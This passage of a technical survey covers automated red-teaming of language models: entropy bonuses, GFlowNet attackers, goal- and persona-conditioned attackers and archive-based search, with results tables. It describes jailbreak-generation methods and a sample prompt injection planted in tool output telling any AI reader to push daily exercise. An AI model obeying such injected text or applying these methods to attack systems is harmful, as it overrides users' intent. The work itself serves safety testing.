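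weight = 0.01 + (w − 0.01) × (0.8 − r̄) / 0.8 if r̄ is below 0.8, and 0.01 otherwise.

Here w is the maximum weight. With w = 0.1, a batch with an average reward of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.078, and one with 0.8 or more gives 0.01. The bonus therefore has the most weight when the attacker's rewards are low and the least once it has found something that works, which is when its incentive to settle on one strategy is strongest.

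The bonus was hard to tune. At w = 0.1 it kept entropy moderate, but at w = 0.15 it overwhelmed the rest of the training signal, entropy rose sharply, and the attacker wrote incoherent text.

The second method, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), reweights training updates instead of adding a bonus. It estimates whether training on each token would raise or lower entropy, then strengthens one group of updates and weakens the other until the estimated net change in entropy is zero. The adjustment never exceeded about 12%, which suggests that the two groups were already nearly balanced.

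Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers in the same way apart from these methods. Each wrote eight attacks on every test goal.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus, w = 0.1 | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

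The entropy bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten points. OPEFO didn't lower the success rate, but it changed the attacks little. With both methods, the attacker still placed its requests inside fictional or professional scenarios.

This evidence comes from one training run per method and from reading samples, without a count of strategies. Rewarding the attacker partly for following the approach in its instructions may also have restricted its choices. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions, but did not try it.

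### What defenders of novelty bonuses can answer

The entropy experiments do not refute novelty bonuses, because Bullwinkel and colleagues never scored attacks against a history of earlier ones. The strongest evidence for these bonuses comes from a very small attacker writing prompts of up to 20 tokens, which leave little room for an elaborate strategy. It is therefore still unclear whether a large attacker writing long prompts would vary its strategies to earn an embedding bonus.

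Some of the poor results may also be due to the bonus weights. Hong and colleagues used the same weights throughout. When Zhao and colleagues applied those defaults to the better-defended Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, the curiosity attacker's success rate fell sharply. Choosing weights for each target might have worked better, but it would take extra training runs. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing PPO with EIPO, which gives the main reward priority over the bonuses.

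A developer could also change the encoder. Both teams used general-purpose sentence encoders, which place texts close together mainly when they are about similar things. With an encoder trained to place attacks that use the same strategy close together, whatever their subject, the same formula would reward a change of strategy. The quality of the bonus would then be limited by the examples of strategies used to train the encoder.

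### Rewarding new strategies directly

Bullwinkel and colleagues proposed a separate reward for strategies that differ from those in earlier attacks or in the same GRPO group, but did not test it. A simple version would label each attack's strategy and reward it by the share of its group that used a different one. Suppose a group contains six attacks written as thrillers and two written as training courses, and all eight succeed. The success reward alone gives every attack an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group. The novelty reward is 0.25 for each thriller and 0.75 for each training course, which gives advantages of −0.58 and +1.73 after normalisation, so training would favour the rarer strategy.

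The novelty weight matters when the rare strategy fails. If both training courses fail, the success reward gives each thriller +0.58 and each training course −1.73. With equal weights, the two rewards cancel exactly, and training doesn't favor the attacks that work. With half the weight on novelty, each training course has a total advantage of −0.87, so training still moves the attacker away from them, but more slowly than it would without the bonus.

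A developer could give the novelty reward only to successful attacks, so that the attacker couldn't earn it for useless variety. But the attacker would then get no reward for trying an unfamiliar strategy that fails at first and might succeed with practice. The bonus also depends on the labels. If thrillers and training courses share a label, all eight attacks receive the same novelty reward and the bonus has no effect.

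## Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

With a novelty bonus, the attacker still maximises its reward, and the bonus only changes which attack earns the most. A developer can choose a different aim and train the attacker to write each attack as often as its reward warrants:

p(y) = R(y) / Z.

Here p(y) is the probability that the attacker writes attack y, R(y) is the attack's reward, which must be positive, and Z, the partition function, is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. If the only possible attacks are a thriller framing with reward 1.0, a training course with reward 0.9 and a translation exercise with reward 0.1, then Z is 2.0, and the attacker should write them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. This rule keeps the training course, which reward maximisation would drop, because it works almost as well as the thriller framing.

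Sampling in proportion to reward also produces failed attacks, which can make up a large share of the output when failures are common. Suppose ten successful attacks earn 0.9 each and 10,000 failed attacks earn 0.01 each. The successes' rewards add up to 9 and the failures' to 100, so 92% of the attacker's output would fail. Developers therefore often raise the judge's score to a high power before using it as the reward.

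### From flows to a loss

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models that learn to sample in this way. An early use was the design of molecules. The model adds one building block at a time, and the reward is the estimated strength with which the finished molecule binds to a protein. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare the process to water running through pipes. For text, Z units of water enter at the empty prompt and divide at each step according to the probabilities of the next token. The amount that arrives at a finished prompt should equal its reward. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prompt, so the amount arriving there is Z × p(y), and the condition is

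Z × p(y) = R(y).

(A molecule is harder, because the model can add the same blocks in several orders.) Taking logarithms and squaring the difference between the two sides gives the trajectory balance loss:

loss(y) = (log Z + log p(y) − log R(y))².

Nobody can compute Z directly, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The method instead learns Z alongside the attacker's weights. If the loss reaches zero for every prompt, then p(y) = R(y) / Z for the learned value of Z. Because the probabilities add up to one, that value must be the sum of all the rewards.

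A wrong estimate of Z can push training in the wrong direction. If an attacker uses the three framings equally often and Z has its correct value of 2.0, the quantity inside the brackets is −0.41 for the thriller, −0.30 for the training course and +1.90 for the translation. A negative value means that the attacker writes the attack too rarely, so training makes the first two more likely and the translation less likely. If the learned Z is 0.1, the values are −3.40, −3.30 and −1.10, and training raises the probability of anything the attacker writes, including translations. If Z is 10, all three values are positive and training lowers every probability. These errors cancel on average over the attacker's own samples, just as subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, but they add noise within a small batch.

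### Replaying earlier attacks

The condition has to hold for every prompt, so a developer can compute the loss on any prompt, even one the current attacker would hardly ever write. Training can therefore draw some of each batch from a replay buffer, a store of earlier attacks and their rewards.

An ordinary policy gradient cannot reuse old attacks so easily, because it estimates an average over what the attacker writes now. Each old attack needs a weight, equal to its current probability divided by its probability when the attacker wrote it. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that these weights usually make the estimate very noisy and that trajectory balance does not need them. Suppose the attacker once wrote training courses 20% of the time and now writes them 0.1% of the time. A weighted policy gradient would give a stored training course a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, compared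 with 1 for a new attack. Trajectory balance gives both the same weight. The stored course's probability is 450 times below the 45% it should have, so its loss is (log 450)², or about 37, and the update strongly raises its probability.

A buffer can therefore restore attacks that the attacker has dropped, but it cannot supply an attack that the attacker never found.

### A two-stage attacker

The first team to apply GFlowNets to red teaming was Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. Their attacker was GPT-2, which they first fine-tuned on 3,003 harmful prompts from public datasets. The target answers each new prompt x five times, and the judge gives each answer a score s, the probability that it is toxic. The reward is

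R(x) = exp(average of log s / β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ),

where π₀ is the fine-tuned starting model. The constants β and γ are temperatures: a lower β gives more weight to the judge, and a lower γ gives more weight to prompts that the starting model finds natural. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 1. The first factor is then the geometric mean of the five scores, raised to the tenth power.

That makes the reward very sensitive to an occasional refusal. Five answers that each score 0.9 give a first factor of 0.35. If the target refuses once and that answer scores 0.01, the factor drops to 0.00004, about 8,000 times lower, even though four of the five answers are still harmful.

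The second factor can matter even more. Lee and colleagues describe three grammatical prompts that all earn nearly full marks for toxicity. The starting model's log-probability is −26 for one of them and −83 and −88 for the others, so the first should appear at least 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. Longer and more specific prompts are each improbable under any language model, but there are far more of them, so the attacker will still write some. Still, the starting model's preferences strongly shape the result in this example.

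In the first stage, the attacker trained for 5,000 updates with batches of 128 prompts. Each prompt had an equal chance of coming from the replay buffer or being a new attack. The attacker wrote some of the new attacks at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2.0, which made its word choices more predictable or more varied than usual.

The second stage discards this attacker but keeps its prompts that have a toxicity score above 0.7 and a log-probability above −100 under the starting model. Lee and colleagues then fine-tune the starting model to make these prompts as likely as possible. Every kept prompt counts equally, whatever its reward. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the second stage took about two hours and the first took nearly 42.

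### What the two stages achieved

For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained one attacker with a plain policy gradient and a KL penalty, and another with PPO and Hong and colleagues' novelty bonuses. They also tested the fine-tuned starting model and a version of GPT-2 given five example attacks. The table gives success rates for attackers trained against Google's Gemma-2b-it, first against that model and then against two models not used in training.

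| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Five examples, no training | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% |
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PPO with novelty bonuses | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GFlowNet stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| Both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% |

The policy-gradient attacker wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on only one of ten other models, while the two-stage attacker's prompts worked 23% to 77% of the time on each of the ten. Lee and colleagues found that the mean embedding distance between the two-stage attacker's prompts was high at every level of toxicity, so failed prompts do not account for its variety. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it succeeded 81% of the time with a mean distance of 0.83. A larger attacker, Llama-3.2-1B, raised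 the success rate to 93% with the same mean distance.

The GFlowNet stage alone did well against GPT-2 and Dolly, which have little or no safety training, but its success rate fell sharply against the three better-defended targets. Lee and colleagues suspect that successes against such targets are too rare to guide training. When they varied β, the GFlowNet alone lost much of either its variety or its success, depending on the value, while the retrained attacker kept both high at every setting.

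These results are better evidence for the GFlowNet as a way of collecting attacks than as a finished attacker. The second stage, which raised success against Gemma from 12% to 85%, does not sample in proportion to reward. It imitates a filtered collection in which every prompt has equal weight. To check whether the GFlowNet was necessary, Lee and colleagues tried to fill the collection with attacks from the novelty-bonus attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat. That attacker found none that passed the filter, while the GFlowNet found 9,021. Because Llama-2-7b-chat is a hard target, this test does not show whether retraining on the novelty-bonus attacker's attacks would work as well on an easier target, where that attacker does succeed.

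### How different is this from a KL penalty?

Lee and colleagues argue that most RL algorithms are unsuitable for finding diverse prompts because they concentrate on the actions with the highest reward. That is true of RL without a penalty. With a KL penalty, the best attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β), which is already a form of reward-proportional sampling. If a developer sets

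log R(x) = r(x)/β + log π₀(x),

the two methods aim at exactly the same attacker. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that for sequences, GFlowNets are equivalent to RL with an entropy bonus.

The updates match too, as long as the attacker trains only on its own current output. The gradient of the trajectory balance loss is then

2 × average of (log p(x) − log R(x)) × gradient of log p(x),

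where log Z has dropped out because it is the same for every prompt. The gradient of the KL-penalised reward is

average of (r(x) − β log(p(x)/π₀(x))) × gradient of log p(x).

Substituting the definition of log R turns the second bracket into −β × (log p(x) − log R(x)). Lowering the loss therefore moves the weights in the same direction as raising the penalised reward. Whitammer and colleagues prove the equivalent result that trajectory balance on the model's own samples minimises a KL divergence.

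In practice, the methods differ in their choice of reward, their data and how they handle the penalty. When the starting model uses the three framings equally often, the reward makes less difference than one would expect from the methods' names.

| Method | Thriller (score 1.0) | Training course (0.9) | Translation (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the score | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Lee and colleagues' reward, β = 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
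| RL with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The GFlowNet uses the logarithm of the score and the KL-penalised attacker uses the score itself, but at β = 0.1 their target distributions are almost identical. Both give the thriller a much higher probability than sampling in proportion to the score would.

Off-policy training, meaning training on prompts that the current attacker did not write, is a more substantial difference. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) suggests that it helps most when the target distribution has many separate peaks, but leaves open how best to choose the training samples. Red teaming plausibly has such a distribution, since successful attacks of different kinds have little text in common.

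The penalty also has a more reliable effect in trajectory balance. GRPO rescales the rewards, which can weaken a KL penalty, but in trajectory balance log p and log R have fixed weights in the loss.

The collapse of the policy-gradient attacker is therefore weak evidence against RL itself. Lee and colleagues trained it on a KL-penalised objective whose optimal attacker writes varied prompts, so its collapse to a single prompt must come from either a failure of training or a penalty too weak to matter. A fairer test would give KL-penalised RL the same reward and replay buffer. The nearest evidence comes from outside red teaming. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) extended the equivalence to objects that a model can build in several orders. On several sampling problems, they found that standard RL algorithms with an entropy bonus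 were competitive with GFlowNet methods, and sometimes better.

### Comparing attacks in pairs

Kwon and colleagues attribute much of the GFlowNet's instability to the learned Z. Their Stable-GFlowNet removes it by comparing two attacks from the same batch. For each attack, let f(y) = log p(y) − log R(y). At the optimum, f equals −log Z for every attack, so any two attacks should have the same f. The contrastive loss is

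loss(y₁, y₂) = (f(y₁) − f(y₂))²,

and Z no longer appears. If the thriller earns 1.0 and the training course 0.9, the loss is zero when the attacker writes thrillers 1.11 times as often as training courses, whatever the total of all rewards may be.

This loss has the same optimum. For two independent samples, the average of (f(y₁) − f(y₂))² is twice the variance of f, which is zero only if f has the same value, C, for every attack that the attacker can write. A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so f equals C everywhere and p(y) = e^C × R(y). The probabilities add up to one, so e^C equals 1/Z.

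Kwon and colleagues also show that, on average, the contrastive loss updates each attack according to the difference between its f and the mean f of the attacker's outputs. GRPO likewise compares each reward with the mean of its group. So on new attacks, the contrastive loss amounts to a policy gradient with an entropy bonus and a group-average baseline.

### Why a collapsed attacker can stay collapsed

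The proof covers a loss of exactly zero, but a loss near zero proves much less. Suppose an attacker writes thrillers 98% of the time and training courses and translations 1% of the time each. For a thriller and a training course the contrastive loss is

(log(0.98/0.01) − log(1.0/0.9))² = (4.59 − 0.11)² ≈ 20,

which is a very strong signal that something is wrong. But only about 2% of random pairs contain one of each. In 96% of pairs both attacks are thrillers, and their loss is zero.

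The average loss over all pairs is 0.50. An attacker that uses the three framings equally often is much closer to the ideal shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, yet its average loss is 2.25. If the first attacker collapses further, so that each of the two rarer framings appears only once in 10,000 attacks, its loss falls to 0.03. A developer who watched only the loss would think training was going well. The average update still points in the right direction, but its effect on an attack shrinks with the attack's probability. Most batches also contain neither of the rarer framings.

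The learned Z fails in the same way. For the attacker that writes thrillers 98% of the time, the Z that best fits its own samples is about 1.1, close to the reward of the thriller alone, while the true sum is 2.0.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a general version of this point. The distance between the attacker's distribution and the ideal one is at most a constant times

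√(coverage factor × average loss).

Each attack has a share of the total disagreement between the two distributions and a share of the training samples. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of the first share to the second. When the collapsed attacker trains only on its own output, training courses make up 46% of the disagreement and 1% of the samples, so the factor is 46. If half of each batch comes from a buffer that holds the three framings equally, training courses rise to 17% of the samples and the factor falls to 2.7. A small loss is then much stronger evidence that the two distributions agree.

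This is the best argument for off-policy training, and it applies to both GFlowNet losses, but it depends on what the buffer contains. Kwon and colleagues build each batch from eight new attacks and four stored ones. Their buffer holds 1,000 attacks and admits only those with a reasonable reward and a cosine similarity below 0.4 to the attacks already stored. This rule directly favours variety, as a novelty bonus does, so their attacker's diversity may come from the buffer as well as from the loss.

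### Pruning noisy comparisons

Rewards are noisy because the target can answer the same attack differently each time and the judge's scores vary. A pairwise loss includes the noise from both rewards, so Kwon and colleagues ignore a pair unless its log-rewards differ by more than a threshold σ, which they set to 0.5. For example, they ignore a pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 but use one with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5.

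They prove that the optimum stays the same if the remaining comparisons connect all the attacks, directly or through others. In the example of the three framings, thrillers and training courses have log-rewards only 0.11 apart, so pruning removes the comparison between them, which had a loss of 20. The attacker can still learn their correct ratio by comparing each with translations, but when it rarely produces training courses or translations, those two are paired only about once in 5,000 draws. Pruning could therefore slow recovery from a collapse onto one of two equally good attacks, unless the buffer supplies the missing comparisons.

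In practice, moderate pruning did no visible harm. Even at σ = 1, it removed fewer than 30% of pairs, and every batch stayed connected. At σ = 7, attacks succeeded about as often, but the number of distinct attacks dropped considerably.

Kwon and colleagues also tested the losses on a problem whose ideal distribution is known, a 16 × 16 grid with four rewarded peaks and random noise in the rewards. Trajectory balance explored one peak poorly, and the contrastive loss covered it better, with or without pruning. When σ exceeded 3, the comparisons no longer connected the whole grid and training did not converge.

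### Keeping the attacks fluent

Toxicity classifiers often give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, which is high enough that an attacker sampling in proportion to reward will produce it. Multiplying the reward by the starting model's probability prevents this, but it also steers the attacker towards prompts that model was already likely to generate. Kwon and colleagues replace the multiplication with a filter. They take the seven tokens of a prompt that are least likely under the starting model, average their log-probabilities, and cut the reward to almost zero if the average is too low. A cut-off of about −10, or a probability of roughly one in 22,000, gave the best balance between success and variety. A prompt can therefore contain a few rare words, such as names, but not a long run of improbable ones. A cut-off on the probability of the whole prompt works less well because it penalises length.

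They tested each version of the reward with a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker, counting distinct successful attacks among 1,024 attempts.

| Reward | Trajectory balance | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score × starting model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Score, with cut-off on the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Score, with cut-off on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

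The change of reward accounts for more of the improvement than the change of loss. Replacing the starting model's probability with the fluency filter multiplied the count by almost five under trajectory balance, before Z was removed. This fits the mathematics of the KL penalty, where the starting model's probability is the term that keeps the attacker close to that model. The result also means that part of the collapse in the earlier GFlowNet attackers came from sampling correctly from a narrow target.

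### What the new loss adds

With the fluency filter in place, Kwon and colleagues compared the losses. They included two simpler ways of removing Z, which replace it with the mean or median of f in each batch.

| Loss | Distinct attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch mean in place of Z | 106 | 91.4% |
| Batch median in place of Z | 110 | 86.7% |
| Contrastive | 108 | 82.9% |
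| Contrastive with pruning | 121 | 92.2% |

Training with any of the losses that lack a learned Z produced at least 58% more distinct attacks than trajectory balance, so the learned Z does seem to be a problem. Kwon and colleagues concede that the contrastive loss alone is no better than the simpler alternatives. They value it because it works on pairs, which pruning requires.

The contrastive and batch-mean losses are the same up to a factor of two. Averaged over all the pairs in a batch, (f(y₁) − f(y₂))² equals twice the variance of f within the batch, and the batch-mean loss is that variance. Their success rates still differ by 8.5 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the method. Pruning raised the success rate by 9.3 points over the contrastive loss but by less than one point over the batch mean. The full method averaged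 134 distinct attacks with a standard deviation of 13 over three runs of the main experiment, so pruning's gain of 13 attacks is also about one standard deviation. Dropping the learned Z improved results by much more than this variation, but pruning did not.

Kwon and colleagues note that Stable-GFlowNet inherits any bias in its judge. They also tested only single prompts, not whole conversations.

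### A replication in English and Turkish

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026), from the telecommunications company Turkcell and Yıldız Technical University, rebuilt the two-stage method with newer models. It used Qwen3-1.7B as the attacker, Gemma3-4B as the target and Qwen3Guard-8B as the judge, and counted an attack as successful if the average score of five answers exceeded 0.5.

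The attacker succeeded 8% of the time after fine-tuning on example attacks alone, and 79% of the time after the GFlowNet and retraining stages. The average cosine similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so the attacks became more varied as they became more effective. With most of the RL attackers in earlier studies, attacks became less varied as they became more effective. Ozcam and colleagues did not report results for the GFlowNet stage alone or train an RL attacker for comparison, so the result supports the combined method but does not show which part made the attacks more varied.

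They also prepared a second set of training examples. They removed near-duplicates from Lee and colleagues' data, which left 2,500 prompts, and added 600 of their own that use various manipulations. The new set improved results in both languages, so an attacker's starting examples still matter after two further stages of training.

The Turkish attackers, which trained on translations of the same examples, succeeded more often than the English ones, but their attacks resembled each other more. The Turkish attacks may really be less varied, or the encoder may separate Turkish sentences less well. A test on a larger model, Gemma3-12B, supports the first explanation. The English attacks kept their high success rate while the Turkish ones lost much of theirs, which would be expected if the Turkish attackers relied on fewer weaknesses. But the larger model may also resist harmful requests in Turkish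 better than the smaller one does.

Training with Llama Guard 3 instead of Qwen3Guard made the Turkish attacks more successful but less varied, and the English attacks less successful but more varied. An attacker that samples in proportion to reward generates attacks in proportion to how highly its judge scores them, so if the judge scores two languages differently, the distribution of attacks will also differ between them.

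## Conditioning the attacker on goals, personas and risk categories

Novelty bonuses and reward-proportional sampling both leave the attacker to find variety on its own. A developer can instead supply variety by drawing a random condition before each attempt, such as a harm to aim for, a person to imitate or a style to use. The attacker receives the condition in its instructions and earns its full reward only if its attack succeeds and meets the condition.

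An identity from information theory shows how much this can add. If X is the attack, G is the condition and H is entropy, then

H(X) = I(X; G) + H(X | G).

The mutual information I(X; G) measures how far the condition G determines the attack X, and H(X | G) measures the variety that remains among attacks on the same condition. With 100 equally common goals, I(X; G) is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An attacker reaches that limit if it writes one fixed attack for each goal and no two goals share an attack. If it has ten equally common attacks for each goal, with none shared between goals, its total entropy is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. If it ignores the goal, I(X; G) is zero and it behaves like an ordinary RL attacker.

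Rewarding success still pushes the entropy of attacks for a given goal, H(X | G), towards zero. A conditioned attacker therefore tends to find one best attack per goal instead of one overall, and these attacks may all share a template.

### Writing the goals and their scoring rules

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits red teaming into two steps. A language model not trained to attack writes a long, varied list of goals, and RL then trains the attacker to achieve them. This uses prompting to get variety and RL to get successful attacks, which is what each method does well.

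They obtain goals in two ways. For prompt injection, they show a language model a couple of example goals and ask for 200 more that are as diverse as possible. Separate requests cover phrases to repeat, questions to answer, web addresses to link to and styles to write in. For unsafe content, they start from an existing dataset of people's attempts to provoke a chatbot. A language model turns each attempt into a goal and a criterion for success, giving 5,000 training examples and 654 test examples.

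The instructions for this step require narrow criteria. If the goal is an explanation of embezzlement, the criterion must mention embezzlement, not just crime in general. Otherwise an answer about embezzlement would also earn the reward for a goal about car theft, and the attacker could use one attack for both.

Each goal is then used in three places in the training loop. It appears as an instruction in the attacker's prompt. It also supplies an example attack, usually a plain request that does not work. Its criterion becomes a yes-or-no question for a judge model, and the probability the judge assigns to "yes" is the rule-based reward.

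### One goal from start to finish

One goal is to persuade the user to exercise every day, and its criterion is that the answer "urges daily exercise". The attacker reads the goal and an example, a sentence asking any AI that reads it to recommend daily exercise. It then writes its own version, which the developer places in a tool's output. The target reads that output while answering a user's unrelated question, and the judge decides whether the answer meets the criterion.

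Beutel and colleagues also reward the attack for staying close to its example. They pass the cosine similarity of the two embeddings through a function that rises steeply around 0.75:

anchor = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (similarity − 0.75))).

The total reward is the product of these rewards and a factor between 0.5 and 1 that favours short attacks. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the similarity is 0.85, the anchor is 0.73 and a short attack earns about 0.66.

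Now suppose the attacker has a reliable injection that makes the target announce that the user has won a car, and submits it for the exercise goal. The judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.01. With a similarity of 0.70 the anchor is 0.38, so the reward is 0.004. A general reward for making the target follow injected instructions would have given this attack the maximum score, whatever the goal. Under per-goal rules, if the list holds 200 equally common goals, the car injection succeeds on one of them, and the attacker has to write something different for the other 199.

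The anchor can discourage disguised attacks, because it rewards resemblance to a request known not to work. An attack that disguises its purpose, and so has a similarity of only 0.65, gets an anchor of 0.27. It must succeed 2.7 times as often as the attack at 0.85 to earn the same reward.

### Personas

The condition can also be a persona. In *PersonaTeaming*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple had GPT-4o rewrite up to 150 harmful requests from a public benchmark as a given persona might put them, instead of training an attacker. Some personas were experts in manipulation, and others were ordinary users with a job, a home town and political views. The baseline, an archive method called RainbowPlus, rewrote the requests by risk category and attack style only. The table gives averages over six targets.

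| Persona | Attack success rate | Diversity (1 − self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist, fixed | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist, fixed | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother, fixed | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor, fixed | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts, generated for each prompt | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users, generated for each prompt | 16.0% | 0.670 |

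Three of the four fixed personas lowered diversity, because every attack shared elements of the same character. Generated personas raised both measures. But the diversity score counts only single words, so new occupations and home towns can raise it even if the attacks are otherwise the same. There is some evidence of a deeper change. Without personas, the words most typical of successful attacks came mainly from historical framings, while with generated experts they came from a wider range of approaches.

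Choosing personas by score can itself cause collapse. For each prompt, the program generates a new persona, and a language model scores how well the old and new personas suit the prompt. The program keeps the one with the higher score, or the new one if they tie. The researchers report that this rule stopped the pool from settling on a single high-scoring persona.

Personas seem to work best when combined with other conditions. In an earlier version of *PersonaTeaming*, from September 2025, using generated personas of ordinary users without the baseline's categories and styles produced more varied attacks than the baseline but fewer successful ones. It is unclear what would happen if a developer trained an attacker on personas. If the reward depended only on success, the attacker could learn to ignore the persona.

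### Filling a grid without training

Another approach arranges the conditions in a grid and looks for the best attack in each cell. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used ten risk categories and ten attack styles, so one cell might hold a request about fraud written as role play. Their method adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind. It never changes the weights of an attacker. Each iteration has four steps:

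1. The program draws a stored prompt at random and picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the prompt for the new risk category and then for the new style.
3. The program discards the result if it shares too many words with the prompt it came from.
4. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. The prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

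This search cannot collapse the way an RL attacker does, because attacks compete only within a cell. If the thriller, the training course and the translation exercise each have their own cell, each can be replaced only by a better attack in the same cell. Effective prompts still help in other cells, because the program can rewrite them to fit. When Samvelyan and colleagues ignored stored prompts, or rewrote prompts only within their own cells, the search found fewer successful attacks.

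The judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that with a fixed scale, once a cell's prompt reaches the maximum score, no new prompt can replace it.

*Ruby Teaming*, which Han and colleagues published in the same year, adds memory to the grid. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes this memory as an extra dimension that keeps earlier versions of a prompt. It also criticises the original method for storing only one prompt per cell, which limits how many attacks the archive can hold.

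### Training attackers to fill the grid

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* combines such a grid with trained attackers. Its 14 risk categories and 11 styles make 154 cells. The developers fine-tune GPT-2 to write example attacks given their category and style. They then train four copies as GFlowNets, each responsible for some of the styles. Every 400 steps, they reassign the styles according to what each copy writes most. The replay buffer has a separate compartment for each cell, so successful attacks in one cell cannot push out those in another.

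For a category c and a style s, the reward for attack x with answer y is the average over the target's answers of

p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y),

where the p terms are the probabilities that judges give to the requested category and style, and r is the probability that the answer is unsafe. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the reward is 0.65. If the attacker receives a request for slang but writes its usual hypothetical scenario, p(s | x) might be 0.05 and the reward falls to 0.04.

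The table shows the share of cells that each method filled for three targets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Conditioned fine-tuning, no RL | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Full method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Fine-tuning on labelled examples alone filled at least as many cells as the unconditioned GFlowNet on every target. Conditioning therefore seems to matter more for coverage than the choice of training algorithm. The comparison with the archive methods is less fair, because those methods started from the raw datasets while the trained attackers learned from an improved version.

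Any prompt with the right labels fills a cell, even if the attack fails. The study also reports the sum of the judge's unsafe probabilities over all filled cells. Dividing that sum by the number of filled cells gives a rough average unsafe probability of 0.62 to 0.86 for the full method, depending on the target, and 0.67 to 0.82 for the GFlowNet. The full method reached more kinds of attack, but its attacks were about as strong as the GFlowNet's.

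The study also attributes poor coverage to the use of a single attacker, but the evidence for this is thin. Against Gemma, two attackers filled 96% of the grid, and four and eight attackers each filled 98%. The study did not test one conditioned attacker.

### When the attacker ignores the condition

An attacker learns to follow a condition only if doing so raises its reward. In their experiments on unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged the rule-based reward for meeting the goal with the score of a general moderation classifier. Suppose one attack always draws an answer that the classifier flags but that never meets the goal, for an average reward of 0.5. Another attack pursues the goal, and 45% of its answers both meet the goal and are flagged, while the rest do neither. Its average reward is 0.45, so the attacker gets more reward by ignoring the goal.

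The attacker trained on single attempts succeeded 89% of the time according to the classifier but only 15% of the time according to the per-goal rules. Attackers that made several attempts in a row succeeded 3% of the time according to those rules. When Beutel and colleagues removed the anchor to the examples, the rule-based reward hardly made the attacks more varied than training on the classifier alone. They ran each of these settings only once, but the results suggest that much of the variety came from the examples and not from the scoring rules.

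The best solution is to multiply the scores, as in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. In the example above, the attack that ignores the goal would then earn nothing and the other would still earn 0.45. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplying these two scores but do not test it. With multiplication, however, most early attacks would earn almost nothing, which leaves the attacker little to learn from. Fine-tuning on labelled examples first, as in the grid method, makes a matching attack more likely from the start. The problem also disappears when the rule is the only measure of success, as in the experiments on prompt injection.

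### One strategy for every goal

An attacker that pursues every goal can still use the same approach for all of them. Beutel and colleagues show two attacks that ask for different kinds of harm, but both request a satirical newspaper column with nearly the same headline. Tava's attackers trained on 96 goals and still came to rely heavily on hypothetical framing.

Grids that include style address this directly, but a full grid may still contain only a few ideas, because one prompt can fit several styles. A hypothetical scenario with spelling mistakes, for example, could count as a hypothetical or as a misspelling. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed their word-overlap filter, the same effective prompts spread across many cells. The archive's self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79, and its success rate rose from 92% to 99%.

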